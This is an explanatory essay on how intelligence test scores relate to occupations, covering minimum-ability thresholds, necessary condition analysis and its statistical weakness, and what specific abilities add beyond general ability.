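Workers in an occupation one standard deviation above average in prestige would have an average IQ of about 110, and those in an occupation one standard deviation below would average about 90. About 95% of workers would score between 88 and 132 in the first occupation and between 68 and 112 in the second. A randomly chosen worker from the less prestigious occupation would outscore one from the other about 11% of the time. Test scores of American soldiers in the Second World War, sorted by civilian job, overlapped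 in the same way. The lowest-scoring lawyers were close to the average for truck drivers, and the highest-scoring truck drivers were well above the average for lawyers.

Intelligence test scores vary less in prestigious occupations than in others. Some psychologists take this as a sign that demanding jobs require a minimum ability, which keeps low scorers out, while high scorers can still take simple jobs. But the minimum may come from university admissions rather than the work itself. Lawyers and doctors have to get through universities that select on grades and entrance tests, and people who are rejected never get to show whether they could have done the job.

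A better way to check is to remove the filter and see who fails. Consultants came close to doing this in the 1990s, when they designed a police entrance test for Nassau County, New York, that dropped almost every mental requirement except reading above the 1st percentile. Gottfredson writes that high failure rates in training and poor policing followed. A real minimum would produce these results, but Gottfredson had published criticism of the test, and her account gives no figure for the minimum.

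Necessary condition analysis, a method introduced by Jan Dul, is used to look for minimum levels in ordinary data. Researchers plot test scores along the bottom of a graph and performance up the side. If high performance requires a minimum score, the top left corner, where people with low scores and high performance would be, should be empty. Researchers then draw a line along the edge of the empty area and divide that area by the area of the whole graph.

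Suppose IQs run from 70 to 130, performance runs from 0 to 10, and the line rises from a performance of 4 at IQ 70 to 10 at IQ 100. The empty triangle above the line has an area of ½ × 30 × 6 = 90 and the graph has an area of 600, so the effect size is 90 / 600 = 0.15. The line also gives the minimum IQ for each level of performance, such as 85 for a performance of 7. Maciej Karwowski, Dul and colleagues applied the method to creativity and concluded that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for it.

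The method's weakness is that an ordinary correlation also empties the corner of the graph where low ability meets high performance. If ability and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a person two standard deviations below average in ability has only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of performing two standard deviations above average. Only 2% of people score that low, so a sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain nobody who combines the two, even though this example assumes no minimum ability. Researchers usually check the result by shuffling the scores at random, but this shows only that the two measures are related. To show a minimum, they would have to find the corner emptier than the correlation alone would make it.

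### Whether more ability stops helping

In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris found no score above which more ability stopped helping, though many people believe there is one, often an IQ of about 120. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had almost no relation to it, and curved lines explained only about 0.1% more of the variance on average than straight ones. Clearer Thinking, a website about decision-making, found much the same in its own data when it compared people with low, average and high IQs, except on a measure of being a good employee. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* lists the idea that ability stops helping above some score among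 five persistent beliefs about ability tests.

In Swedish records of men who had taken ability tests as conscripts at 18 or 19, average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The highest earners were no abler on average than the merely well paid, presumably because luck, family or ambition decides who earns the most. Higher ability could still raise a person's expected wage across the whole range of ability, because this result gives the average ability at each wage rather than the average wage at each level of ability.

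Many separate thresholds would together produce a steady improvement in broad outcomes such as income. If a career or a life involves hundreds of tasks with minimum levels spread evenly along the scale, each extra point of capacity brings a few more within reach, and the total rises in a straight line. Gottfredson makes a related argument about accidents. Any one accident depends mostly on chance and circumstances, but small advantages in foresight add up over a lifetime, as the items of a test do. Broad outcomes therefore can't show whether single tasks have sharp limits, but their steady improvement is evidence against one general threshold above which everyone is equally capable.

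### What narrower abilities add

Under a strict one-number model, two people with the same IQ should be able to do the same jobs equally well, apart from differences in what they have learned. Much research supports something close to this, because tests of particular abilities have usually added little to predictions based on *g*. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* concludes that admission tests predict grades mainly because they measure general ability. It also describes earlier work on two large sets of American school data in which specific abilities often added nothing, except for mathematical knowledge, which improved the prediction of school grades in both.

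*Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis, argues that the older results are questionable because researchers had mostly tested the narrow abilities closest to *g*, which could add little to what *g* already predicted. Other abilities might add more. In *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, Stewart-Williams describes a study by Edwards and DeYoung that removed *g* from the scores and found three remaining abilities: technical ability, processing speed, and a relative strength in either numbers or words. These also predicted income and occupational status, though IQ became more important with age, and technical ability may partly reflect an interest in machines.

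The balance between mathematical and verbal ability matters most for the choice of field. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues followed people who had scored in the top 1% on ability tests by the age of 13. Over the next 25 years, those who had been relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to earn patents and science degrees, and those relatively stronger in verbal reasoning were more likely to write books and work in the humanities. Nearly all of them had enough general ability for either field. Gottfredson's analysis of jobs supports this, because specific abilities distinguished only between occupations at the same level of complexity.

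Both results suggest that general ability relates mainly to the level of work a person can reach, and specific abilities to the kind of work. This fits the capacity model if people merely prefer work that comes more easily to them, but not if a strong verbal reasoner would have failed at physics however much they wanted to succeed. A study of the careers people chose can't show which explanation is right.
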